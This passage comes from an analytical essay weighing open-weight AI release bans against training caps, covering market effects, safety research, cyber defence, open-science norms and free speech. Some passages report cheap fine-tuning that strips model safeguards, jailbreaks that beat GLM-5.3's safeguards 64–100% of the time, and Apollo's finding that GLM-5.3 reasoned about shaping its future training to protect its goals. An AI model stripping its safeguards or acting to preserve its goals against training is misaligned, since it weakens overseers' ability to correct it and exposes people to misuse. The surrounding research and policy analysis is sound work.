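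The release of Kimi K3 gives some reason to doubt that open-weight models do much to weaken the large AI companies. Taboga found that between the market closes of 15 and 17 July 2026, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers of open-weight models, lost 35% and 17% of their value, while contracts that track the expected share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%. Taboga argues that the big American companies lost less because they sell a service, of which the weights are only one part. They also have coding tools, data centres, contracts that regulated customers can accept, and many existing users. A company that mainly sells access to a good model is much more exposed to a competitor's release.

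If that is right, the largest companies lose fairly little when a competitor publishes its weights, and would gain less from a ban than talk of a "moat" suggests. Smaller closed developers might gain more. The evidence fits the revenue figures but is thin, because earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran all moved prices in the same few days.

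### How independent are open models?

Some advocates of open source doubt that it can spread power widely without help. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that only a few organisations can currently supply the data and computing power that large open models need, and they want governments to fund public alternatives. A company such as Meta can stop publishing models at any time or attach stricter terms to the next one. Some critics think openness can strengthen the leading firms. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, takes that criticism seriously but expects some of the technology and skill to spread to others because companies are competing so hard to lead.

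Most people can't run the best open models either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the built-in memory of a $500,000 set of sixteen H100s. Moonshot, the model's developer, ran short of capacity within days of announcing it and paused new subscriptions.

These facts weaken the claim that open weights put frontier AI in everyone's hands. They weaken the economic objection less, because competition requires only that customers have enough hosts to switch between, not that every customer run the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured such services in late 2025, found that many companies hosted open models and that list prices varied less than speed and other features of the service. But customers wanted only a few families of models. Competition among hosts therefore depends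 on a small number of developers regularly releasing new weights, which they do for commercial reasons that may change.

### A release ban and a training cap compared

How much a treaty would entrench the leading AI companies depends on what it forbids. Suppose open-weight models start three months behind closed ones, as Raschka estimated, and a treaty bans either releasing the weights of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP or training such models at all, as the MIRI draft would. Existing models are exempt either way.

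| Part of the objection | Release ban | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developers' lead | Grows to about 15 months after one year and 27 after two | Stays near three months |
| Cheap open substitutes | Existing ones remain but fall behind | Existing ones remain close to the best |
| New competitors at the frontier | Must keep their weights closed | Cannot train a frontier model |
| Approval for small developers | Not needed for training | Needed above 10^22 FLOP |

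The figures for the release ban assume that closed models keep improving at the same pace and that small open models don't catch up. Developers could still publish models below the threshold, and better methods would make those more capable each year, so customers with simple tasks might lose little. Anyone who needed a frontier model would have to buy it from a closed developer.

Under a release ban, Moonshot and DeepSeek could keep their new weights private and sell access, as OpenAI does, so the number of developers need not fall at first. But many customers could not use those new models. A European hospital may be unable to send patient records to a company subject to Chinese intelligence law, though it can now run a Chinese model on its own machines or use a European host. Under a ban, it could do this only with older models. For new ones, it would depend on the few closed developers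 it was allowed to share records with, which would face less price competition. This part of the economic objection applies to a treaty almost as strongly as to a national ban.

A training cap would also apply to closed developers. OpenAI, for example, could not build its next model, so it seems unlikely to benefit from such a treaty. Kimi K3 would still be legal to host and nearly as good as any model on sale, which would restrain closed developers' prices while the halt lasted. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and the companies that have spent the most on future models would presumably bear much of those costs.

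Incumbents would keep some advantages, though. No newcomer could overtake ChatGPT and similar services with a better model. Companies would instead compete on price, products and customer relationships, and the American leaders are already strong in the last two. They could also keep any better models they had trained but not released.

The hardware rules would also favour large operators. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues expect that some owners of small clusters would have to move them into larger data centres and use them remotely. The agreement's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, which would make existing chips more valuable. So the objection that limits protect incumbents is strong against a release ban but only partly right about a training cap.

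### Power over citizens and governments

The political claim is that limits would concentrate power, whatever their effect on prices. Brookings warned in August 2026 that power would become too concentrated if a handful of closed providers dominated American AI. The shutdown ordered in June showed that such dominance also gives the state power. When two or three companies hold the best models, a government can decide who uses them by writing to each company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, which the June order was not. Open weights make that kind of control harder, whether or not the government's reasons are good.

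Scher and colleagues admit that people could misuse parts of their agreement for authoritarian ends, since it would centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built an obedient superintelligence, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. Their economic, military or technological advantage might become so great that nobody could ever remove them. A halt would prevent this and leave time to set up better institutions.

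The MIRI argument is a serious defence of a training cap, but it counts against a release ban. If closed developers may keep training models while nobody may release the weights, one of them is more likely to reach superintelligence well ahead of everyone else. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to side with open-source developers against a treaty that only bans releases.

Open-source developers can also question Scher and colleagues' comparison of their halt with a future in which one company gets far ahead, because open-weight models are only about three months behind. If that gap persisted, many others would soon have systems almost as capable as the leader's. Whether this would prevent a takeover depends on what the leader could do in three months. An AI that rapidly improved itself might, within that time, give its owners a lead no one could challenge, while slower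 progress would give others a chance to catch up. Slower progress would not reassure Scher and colleagues, though, because they expect superintelligence to escape human control, and more copies would mean more chances for this to happen.

The main rejoinder is that a halt freezes existing advantages and hands control to states. Under the MIRI draft, that control would go mostly to the United States and China, which also raises the question of inequality between countries. The two would be the only initial members of the governing council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body. The draft lists remote deactivation as a possible means of verification, so the council might be able to switch off chips around the world if it could not confirm how their owners were using them. Sensitive government facilities could receive less intrusive inspections than commercial ones.

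Ending the halt wouldn't necessarily disperse this power either. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades, and one possible condition for lifting it is the creation of a globally monitored AI development project. They don't say that this would be the only project. If it were, a single organisation would control the technology they fear most, although under more supervision than a private company has today.

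Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. The two vetoes would make it difficult for Washington or Beijing to use the technical body against the other. But the vetoes would not protect citizens when both governments wanted the same thing, such as keeping a capable model away from dissidents. Existing open-weight models would help in that case, because people could keep using them on small clusters without either government's permission.

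The rejoinder is right that the draft would give two governments new powers immediately, while the danger it is meant to prevent may never arrive. But if the halt worked, those governments would not have superintelligence either, and a future government or court could still take the powers away. People who expect a company to build superintelligence within a few years may reasonably accept that trade-off, but those who think this unlikely, or expect the governments to cheat, have little reason to accept it.

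## Would the limits hinder safety research and cyber defence?

Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter argue that open weights help both safety researchers and cyber defenders. The two claims need different evidence, because researchers often want to examine a model's internals, while security teams mostly want to use the model.

### What researchers do with weights

Anyone can study a closed model by sending it prompts and reading the answers, and much safety testing works this way. Other experiments need the weights. A language model processes text in layers containing thousands of units called neurons, each of which takes on a value, called its activation. With the weights, a researcher can record these activations and look for patterns. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in one of Meta's open-weight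 Llama models that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.

A pattern like this might be a coincidence. To test whether a neuron causes a behaviour, researchers switch the neuron off or alter its output, then run the same text again and see whether the model's answer changes.

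Fine-tuning can show what a model would do without its safeguards. A model trained to refuse questions about making a poison may still be able to answer them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for testing open-weight models before and after an attempt to break their safeguards. Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model because they can't change its weights.

Researchers also study how cheaply people can remove safeguards. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for under $200 of computing, and another team needed only about a hundred training examples. This work doesn't always require published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten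 examples and for less than $0.20. But a company can restrict or close such a service at any time.

Published weights also let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. When companies retire old versions of closed models, nobody can replicate findings based on them, as Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) point out in *The Use of Open Models in Research*.

### How much research depends on weights

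Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have made the most careful count of research that requires open weights. For each of eight families of open models, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned it. Of 516 distinct papers from 2019 to 2024, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights, and many of the others only mentioned one. In a separate sample of 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them.

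They sorted the work into eight uses. Five are impossible without weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Prompting doesn't need them. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, the two uses that matter most for safety, usually need weights, but some companies offer limited versions of both for closed models. Companies could in principle offer much more, but Miller and colleagues expect them to keep access narrow to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Whether supervised access could replace publishing the weights is a separate question.

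Their sample began with papers about open models, so it can't show what share of all research depends on weights. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) used software to find 157,446 papers that had used language models since 2023. In the first half of 2026, 87.2% of the papers that used several model families included an open-weight one, and 44.0% of those that used a single family used an open-weight one. Many of these researchers may only have prompted the models, so the figures measure popularity better than need. Much of the recent growth came from Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22.0% of the single-family papers and Meta's Llama in 8.6%. If only the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, researchers could still turn to new Qwen models, but a treaty that included China could end those releases too.

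Neither count isolates safety research, and nobody appears to have measured how much of it needs published weights. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* offers indirect evidence. It counts 954 safety papers in 2026, only 150 of which involved a safety organisation or funder that it tracked. The other 804 presumably include many by university groups with no special access to closed models.

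### Did recent findings need published weights?

Developers usually add safeguards late in training, after a model has learned any dangerous material in its data. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start. They compiled a list of terms common in texts on dangerous biology and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents, between 8% and 10% of the data. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to find harmless documents among those flagged in the data for the last stage of training, and put those back.

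O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text of the kind the filter was meant to remove. These models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning.

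The researchers in this experiment made their own models and then released them for others to study, so they didn't depend on anyone else publishing a frontier model. A ban on releasing models above 10^24 FLOP would not have affected the experiment, but the MIRI draft would have. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training each model on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is more than twice the level at which American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve a run. The filtering also ran for a day and a half on 80 H100s, five times as many as the draft would allow outside a declared facility.

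Research on the inner workings of large models depends more directly on published weights. Many researchers had concluded that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make a model's internals very hard to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how models work, argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper examines Qwen3-32B, which Goodfire could study this way only because Alibaba had published the model. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. If it is roughly right, checking what a model is doing may become much easier.

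On 10 November Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. When they kept the most active 8% or so of the neurons in the tested parts of a Qwen model, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. Eighteen days later an outside group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group agreed that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but found that the number needed still rises. It also calculated that the original Qwen model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, once the count includes a part that Goodfire had left untouched. Without published weights, the group would have needed permission from every developer involved to run these tests.

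Even researchers connected to a closed developer use open models. In a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron, to find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had added (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). They also examined published models that other teams had trained to forget hazardous information about hacking, and found that most of the methods hid the knowledge instead of removing it. Anthropic could have given them one of its own models for some of this work, but then outsiders could not have repeated it.

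Researchers can also study a model by reading its written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran standard tests on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that during these tests the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would affect later training. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended.

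Apollo's researchers found this by reading transcripts, so they didn't need published weights. A closed service that showed the model's full reasoning would have been enough. Højmark and Newman want people to study such reasoning throughout training. Published weights aren't enough for that, because a finished model's weights don't record how it behaved during training. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can see that behaviour.

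### Would smaller models be enough?

Supporters of limits can reply that researchers could do most of this work on models below a threshold. Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues assessed had between 7 and 70 billion weights, because these are cheaper to run and modify. The filtering experiments also give the reply some support. Earlier researchers had suppressed dangerous abilities in models of up to 500 million weights and tested those models with attacks of up to 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues got strong results with a model nearly fourteen times as large, under a much longer attack.

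The result may not extend to the largest models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that one version of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. They think the details of the filter may matter, but developers disclose too little about their filtering for a proper comparison. It's also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. The failure suggests but doesn't prove that results from small models can mislead. The larger gpt-oss model was trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a release threshold at that level would keep its successors from outside researchers trying to settle the question.

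Research on neurons also gets harder as models grow. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A method that traces every important neuron in a small model could therefore become unworkable in a large one.

Older models can also mislead researchers for reasons other than size. In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored how easily people could interpret the neurons of a tiny one-layer language model, and the median score was 0 out of 14. Such results helped turn the field away from studying neurons. Cammarata now blames them on weak tools and, in an early image model, on a design that muddled the later layers. Improved versions of that image model were easy to interpret across a 300-fold range of sizes. Researchers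 who could study only old designs might keep making such mistakes.

Some behaviour may not appear in weak models. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training grew out of its elaborate attempts to work out what would earn a reward. It would be surprising if a much less capable model did the same. So smaller models are probably good enough to develop many methods, but not to learn which dangers the most capable models have.

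How much this matters depends on the kind of limit. Under a training cap, outsiders could keep studying GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which would stay close to the frontier. They would do some of that work under supervision, because Kimi K3 doesn't fit on sixteen H100s. Under a release ban, outsiders would be left with older models, which within a year or two would no longer resemble the ones most people used.

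### Can developers study their own models?

Developers can see far more of their own models than anyone else can, including how the models behave during training, and they sometimes search hard for dangers. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. OpenAI's researchers also produced the discouraging result about filtering in gpt-oss.

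Other companies do less testing. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found in 2025 that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1. But DeepSeek had published R1's weights, which Casper and colleagues say enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. If a treaty had made DeepSeek keep R1 closed, the company might still have skipped the tests, and outsiders could have done little except prompt the model.

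A developer may also prefer not to announce what it finds. Højmark and Newman had to urge companies to publicly disclose any reasoning like GLM-5.3's that they find. Outsiders also don't know whether a method that works on open models works on closed ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's results but regrets that nobody can tell whether they apply to laboratories' unpublished designs. This limits what open weights can do for safety today, since the most capable models are closed, and a release ban would widen the gap between those models and the ones outsiders can study.

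Some safety research exists only because developers publish weights. If nobody could download a powerful new model, fewer people would need to learn how to stop strangers from fine-tuning it, so objectors shouldn't count all work on tamper-resistant models as a loss. Some of that work would still be useful, because thieves can steal closed weights and people would keep using models that are already public.

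### Do defenders need open models?

A security team can use a capable model to search its own software for flaws, write an attack to confirm that a flaw is real, and repair it. An open-weight model lets the team do this without sending another company source code or customer records it may not want to share. The team also keeps the model if a supplier or government withdraws access, as happened with Mythos 5. A closed model's filters may also block defenders, because a request for a working attack looks much the same whoever makes it.

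The most impressive figure from 2026, however, comes from restricted access. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). There seems to be no similar count for defenders using open-weight models.

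Five months later, attackers had something comparable in GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found that it could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious people can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

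The defence argument has some force in the case of GLM-5.3. Attackers already have the model, so forbidding a hospital's security team to use it would only make the hospital weaker. This supports letting defenders use models that are already public, but it doesn't show that Zhipu should have published the model. Project Glasswing helped because defenders got access before attackers did, whereas publication gives both sides the model on the same day, and defenders need time to make repairs.

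Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that open release favours defenders, because an attacker needs only one successful attack while a defender has to guard every route. AI tools are also too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems that most need protection. Early polling suggests that experts increasingly expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. These points count against giving attackers better models, but they don't show that defenders would be safe without those models, and open weights can't be released to one group without the other.

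Publishing model weights also helps people who want to remove safeguards. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of models on the sharing site Hugging Face that had been modified to remove every safeguard, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Developers have begun to use tamper-resistant training and data filtering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their effectiveness in practice a key gap in the evidence. Filtering looks least promising for cyber defence, where Casper and colleagues think it may be hard to remove a model's ability to attack software without also removing its ability to protect it. These studies don't settle whether publication adds much to the harm that attackers could do anyway.

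The July letter was about American policy, and its case for defenders is strongest there. If the United States alone restricted open weights, foreign attackers could use new Chinese models that American security teams might not be allowed to run. A treaty that kept new weights from everyone would remove much of that disadvantage, if people obeyed it. Under a training cap, both sides would keep GLM-5.3, and defenders could spend years repairing the flaws it finds without a steady supply of better models for attackers.

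A release ban would leave defenders worse off. Governments with frontier developers in their territory could keep acquiring stronger closed models for their hackers, and criminals might steal the weights or use prompts that bypass the safeguards. A bank in Brazil or a hospital in Kenya would depend on an American or Chinese company to include it among its trusted defenders. Programmes like Project Glasswing could help many such organisations, but none of the main treaty drafts would require a company to run one.

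## Do the limits violate the openness of science?

Some defenders of open weights appeal to the scientific custom of sharing results so that others can check them and build on them. If a treaty made developers keep new models private, outsiders would have to take many claims about those models on trust. The strength of this objection depends on whether publishing a scientific result requires publishing the weights.

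### The principle and its legal forms

The best-known account of these customs is *The Normative Structure of Science*, in which the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists feel bound by. Under the norm Merton called "communism", discoveries belong to the community, and the discoverer earns recognition but no right to control their use. Secrecy breaks this norm even when it is harmless. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished and whom later writers thought both brilliant and selfish. Under another norm, organised scepticism, scientists suspend judgement until they have tested a claim against evidence and logic. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because experts check one another's work, not because scientists are unusually honest.

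Merton inferred these norms from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant, so they are morally but not legally binding. They also conflict with private property in technology. Merton cites an American court ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public, much as a closed AI company withholds its weights.

Governments endorsed a broader version of the principle in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on Open Science, which UNESCO says 193 countries adopted. The Recommendation covers software and source code as well as papers and data, but it doesn't list model weights among the things that should be open. It isn't binding, and it accepts restrictions for reasons that include national security, provided they are proportionate and justified. It also makes the free circulation of software subject to national laws on safe use. A government could therefore join a release ban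 without abandoning the Recommendation, if it could show that the ban was proportionate.

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), in force since 1976, does bind its members. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications, and obliges states to respect the freedom necessary for research. China has ratified the Covenant but the United States has only signed it, so Article 15 binds only one of the two governments that would lead the coalition in the MIRI draft.

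*General comment No. 25* (2020) is the fullest reading of Article 15 by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. The committee holds that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results. A state may limit that right only by law, to promote the general welfare, and by the least restrictive means that would work. Limits on the content of research need an especially strong justification. The Covenant's drafters left national security off the list of permitted grounds, so a government could not defend a release ban merely as a way to stay ahead of a rival.

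A release ban might still pass this test if its supporters are right about the danger. The committee accepts precaution without full scientific certainty when the harm could be serious and effectively irreversible. It applies precaution more readily to the uses of science than to research itself. But a government would have to show that a milder rule, such as testing models and blocking only those that failed, would not be enough. That would be hard to show for a flat threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because developers have published models above that size since 2023, and Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025.

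The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights urges states to make treaties on dangerous technologies, but it criticises the international drug conventions for hampering research on substances such as cannabis. Officials classified some of these substances as medically worthless on weak evidence, and the committee wants states to revise their policies regularly. An AI treaty could repeat the mistake if nobody had a duty to raise its thresholds when the evidence allowed it.

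### Experiments that nobody can repeat

The best evidence for the objection is that research on closed models is hard to reproduce. A researcher who studies a closed model through a commercial service depends on the company to keep the same model running, and the company can retire it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) points out that the company can also change the hidden instructions and filters around the model without telling anyone. The model may then behave differently from one run to the next. Tan and colleagues add that outsiders testing a closed model often can't verify which version they have.

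Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues found 172 biomedical papers that had used the model. A third of them came out after the retirement, when readers could no longer repeat the experiments on the same model.

The researchers found these papers by searching a medical database for studies that applied a language model, and used GPT-4o to extract the models' names from the abstracts. The 50 most common models accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. About 78% of the mentions were of commercial closed models and 12% were of open-weight ones. In 42% of all mentions, the developer had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within the next two years. GPT-4, the most used model, was due to be retired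 in October 2026.

These figures measure how many experiments will become impossible to repeat exactly, not how many conclusions are wrong, since a different model might well give the same result. They may also understate the problem, because Wolfrath and colleagues had to treat every model still on sale as unchanged. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4's results on questions about materials varied by 9% over time and GPT-3.5's by 19%, because of some mixture of updates and randomness.

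An archived copy of a model's weights doesn't change. Wolfrath and colleagues want researchers to prefer open-weight models when results must stay reproducible for years, and to deposit the weights with the paper. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that studies of closed models include at least one open model for comparison. In software engineering research, problems with access and unclear versions have grown since 2023, even though more of the published code now runs.

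However, open weights help only if somebody keeps them and can run them. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through one commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can now run the study as Sarkar designed it. But one of the four was Google's Gemma 3 12B, and anyone with suitable hardware can still download its weights and run a close approximation of the original tests, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude Sonnet 3.5.

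Keeping the model fixed doesn't guarantee the same answer either. Sarkar gave each model the same prompt several times and asked it to list the prompt's rules and conditions. On average, two lists from Gemma 3 12B shared 94% of their items, but two lists from gpt-oss-120b shared only 39%. Researchers therefore need to name the model and also publish their raw outputs and settings.

A release ban would make all this worse for new models above the threshold, because no outsider could keep a copy. A training cap would do less damage, because existing open weights would stay legal and companies would have fewer new models to replace old ones with. Under either limit, governments could reduce the harm by requiring developers to keep retired models available to researchers.

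### Do open weights meet the standard?

Strict advocates of open source complicate their own side's case by pointing out that weights alone don't let anyone rebuild a model. Tan and colleagues, who support open source, write that open weights provide "only the finished artifact". Without the training data and a record of the developer's choices, outsiders can observe what a model does but can't fully explain why, or confirm the developer's account of how it was made safe. Some purists on r/LocalLLaMA link open source to the scientific ideal of replication. Lee and colleagues quote one who complained that nobody could replicate a single paper since the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

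UNESCO takes a similar view of research software, saying that others generally need open data and a description of the computing environment to replicate the work. By that standard, Kimi K3 is not open science. The OLMo models come much closer, because the research institute AI2 publishes their training data, their code and copies of the models saved during training.

Pragmatists on the forum reply that almost nobody could afford to retrain a large model, and one called the source material "economically useless". That is a fair answer for users but only a partial one for scientists. With the weights, others can repeat an experiment on a finished model, though not the training that produced it. A release ban would remove a real way to check results, even if open-weight developers exaggerate by calling their releases open science.

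If withholding weights broke a scientific duty, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be breaking it now, yet the July letter, which OpenAI and Google signed, does not call on closed developers to publish. Its signatories defend a developer's freedom to publish. Merton's norm makes sharing a duty, so it supports that position only indirectly.

### Findings and working models

Merton's norm is about findings, and he defined knowledge as confirmed, consistent statements of regularities. A file of weights is a product, not a statement. Its developer can report what it learned in making the weights without releasing them, much as an engineer can publish the principle of a new engine. On this reading, a ban on releasing weights does not violate the norm, but the MIRI draft's ban on publishing certain training methods plainly does.

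But a paper about a model's behaviour makes claims about one particular model. In many fields, a sceptical reader can follow the published method and reproduce what was studied. Few readers could do this with a frontier model, even if the developer disclosed everything, so they need access to the original. Biologists face a similar problem with cell lines and bacterial strains, and many journals require authors to supply these to other researchers on request, though they don't expect a laboratory to send a dangerous pathogen to anyone who asks.

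The biological custom seems the better guide for AI. It supports giving the weights, or something close to them, to people who want to check a claim, but not unrestricted public downloads of weights that may be dangerous. UNESCO also allows states to share restricted data or code with specific users under defined criteria.

Article 15 covers more than Merton's norm because it includes the applications of science. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights counts technological instruments among the benefits people have a right to enjoy. A closed service could deliver most of those benefits to anyone who can pay and is accepted by the supplier. However, the committee also reads the article as a right to take part in science, and explicitly includes amateurs. A hobbyist who wants to experiment with altering a model needs the weights, and probably wouldn't qualify for an access scheme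 meant for professional researchers. The right to science gives that person a better argument than the norm of sharing findings does, although states may limit the right.

### Asilomar and the influenza papers

Biologists have accepted limits on their own work before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and put off the most dangerous ones.

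As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. They mostly complied, but not always. In 1977, for instance, a team in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the agency had not yet certified. Officials relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

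Asilomar restricted experiments but left scientists free to publish any work that followed the rules. It is therefore a better precedent for a training cap than for a release ban.

The influenza dispute did concern publication. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a virus that carried a gene from H5N1 bird flu and spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December an American advisory board asked both journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not compel them, but they delayed publication. Influenza researchers also agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

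The limit on publication lasted only a few months. The board wanted health officials and qualified researchers to receive the full details, but nobody had a workable system for choosing the recipients and sending them the material. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. The board reversed its position in March after reading revised versions, though six of its eighteen voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad, and granted it in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

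Asilomar probably worked because the pause was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and their main funder backed the rules. Only a few companies can train frontier models, too, but they are commercial competitors in rival countries, and Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might last for decades. Scientists' willingness to wait a few months in 1974 is weak evidence that such companies would comply for that long.

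The influenza case is a poor guide to whether a release ban would keep weights from spreading. The sensitive result was a handful of mutations, and Fouchier had described part of it at a conference before the board intervened. Nobody can pass on a terabyte of weights in conversation, and companies already keep theirs private. The lack of a system for sharing restricted details is a more useful warning, because a release ban without one would shut out the researchers best able to check a developer's claims. The board could also change its advice within four months, whereas a treaty that required the United States and China to agree to every revision might keep a mistaken limit for years.

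## Are model weights protected speech?

In the United States, the objection that a release ban restricts speech depends on the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". A judge would first ask whether publishing weights counts as speech and, if it does, whether the government has a good enough reason to forbid it. No American court appears to have ruled on whether publishing weights is speech, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) still called the answer unclear. Both sides therefore argue from older cases about encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs, and files for 3D-printing guns.

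### How American courts test limits on speech

A content-neutral rule, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night, applies whatever the speech is about. A content-based rule singles out a topic or message, and judges usually apply strict scrutiny to it. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

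Content-neutral rules usually face intermediate scrutiny. The rule must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. It must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive rule that would work.

A prior restraint stops people from publishing unless an official or judge allows it, rather than punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, divide these restraints into two kinds. A classic prior restraint forbids the publication of particular information, and courts presume it unconstitutional unless publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing scheme, which courts may allow if it has procedural safeguards.

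### The encryption dispute

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence. Programmers and companies objected that the rules harmed privacy and trade, and that foreigners could already get good encryption elsewhere.

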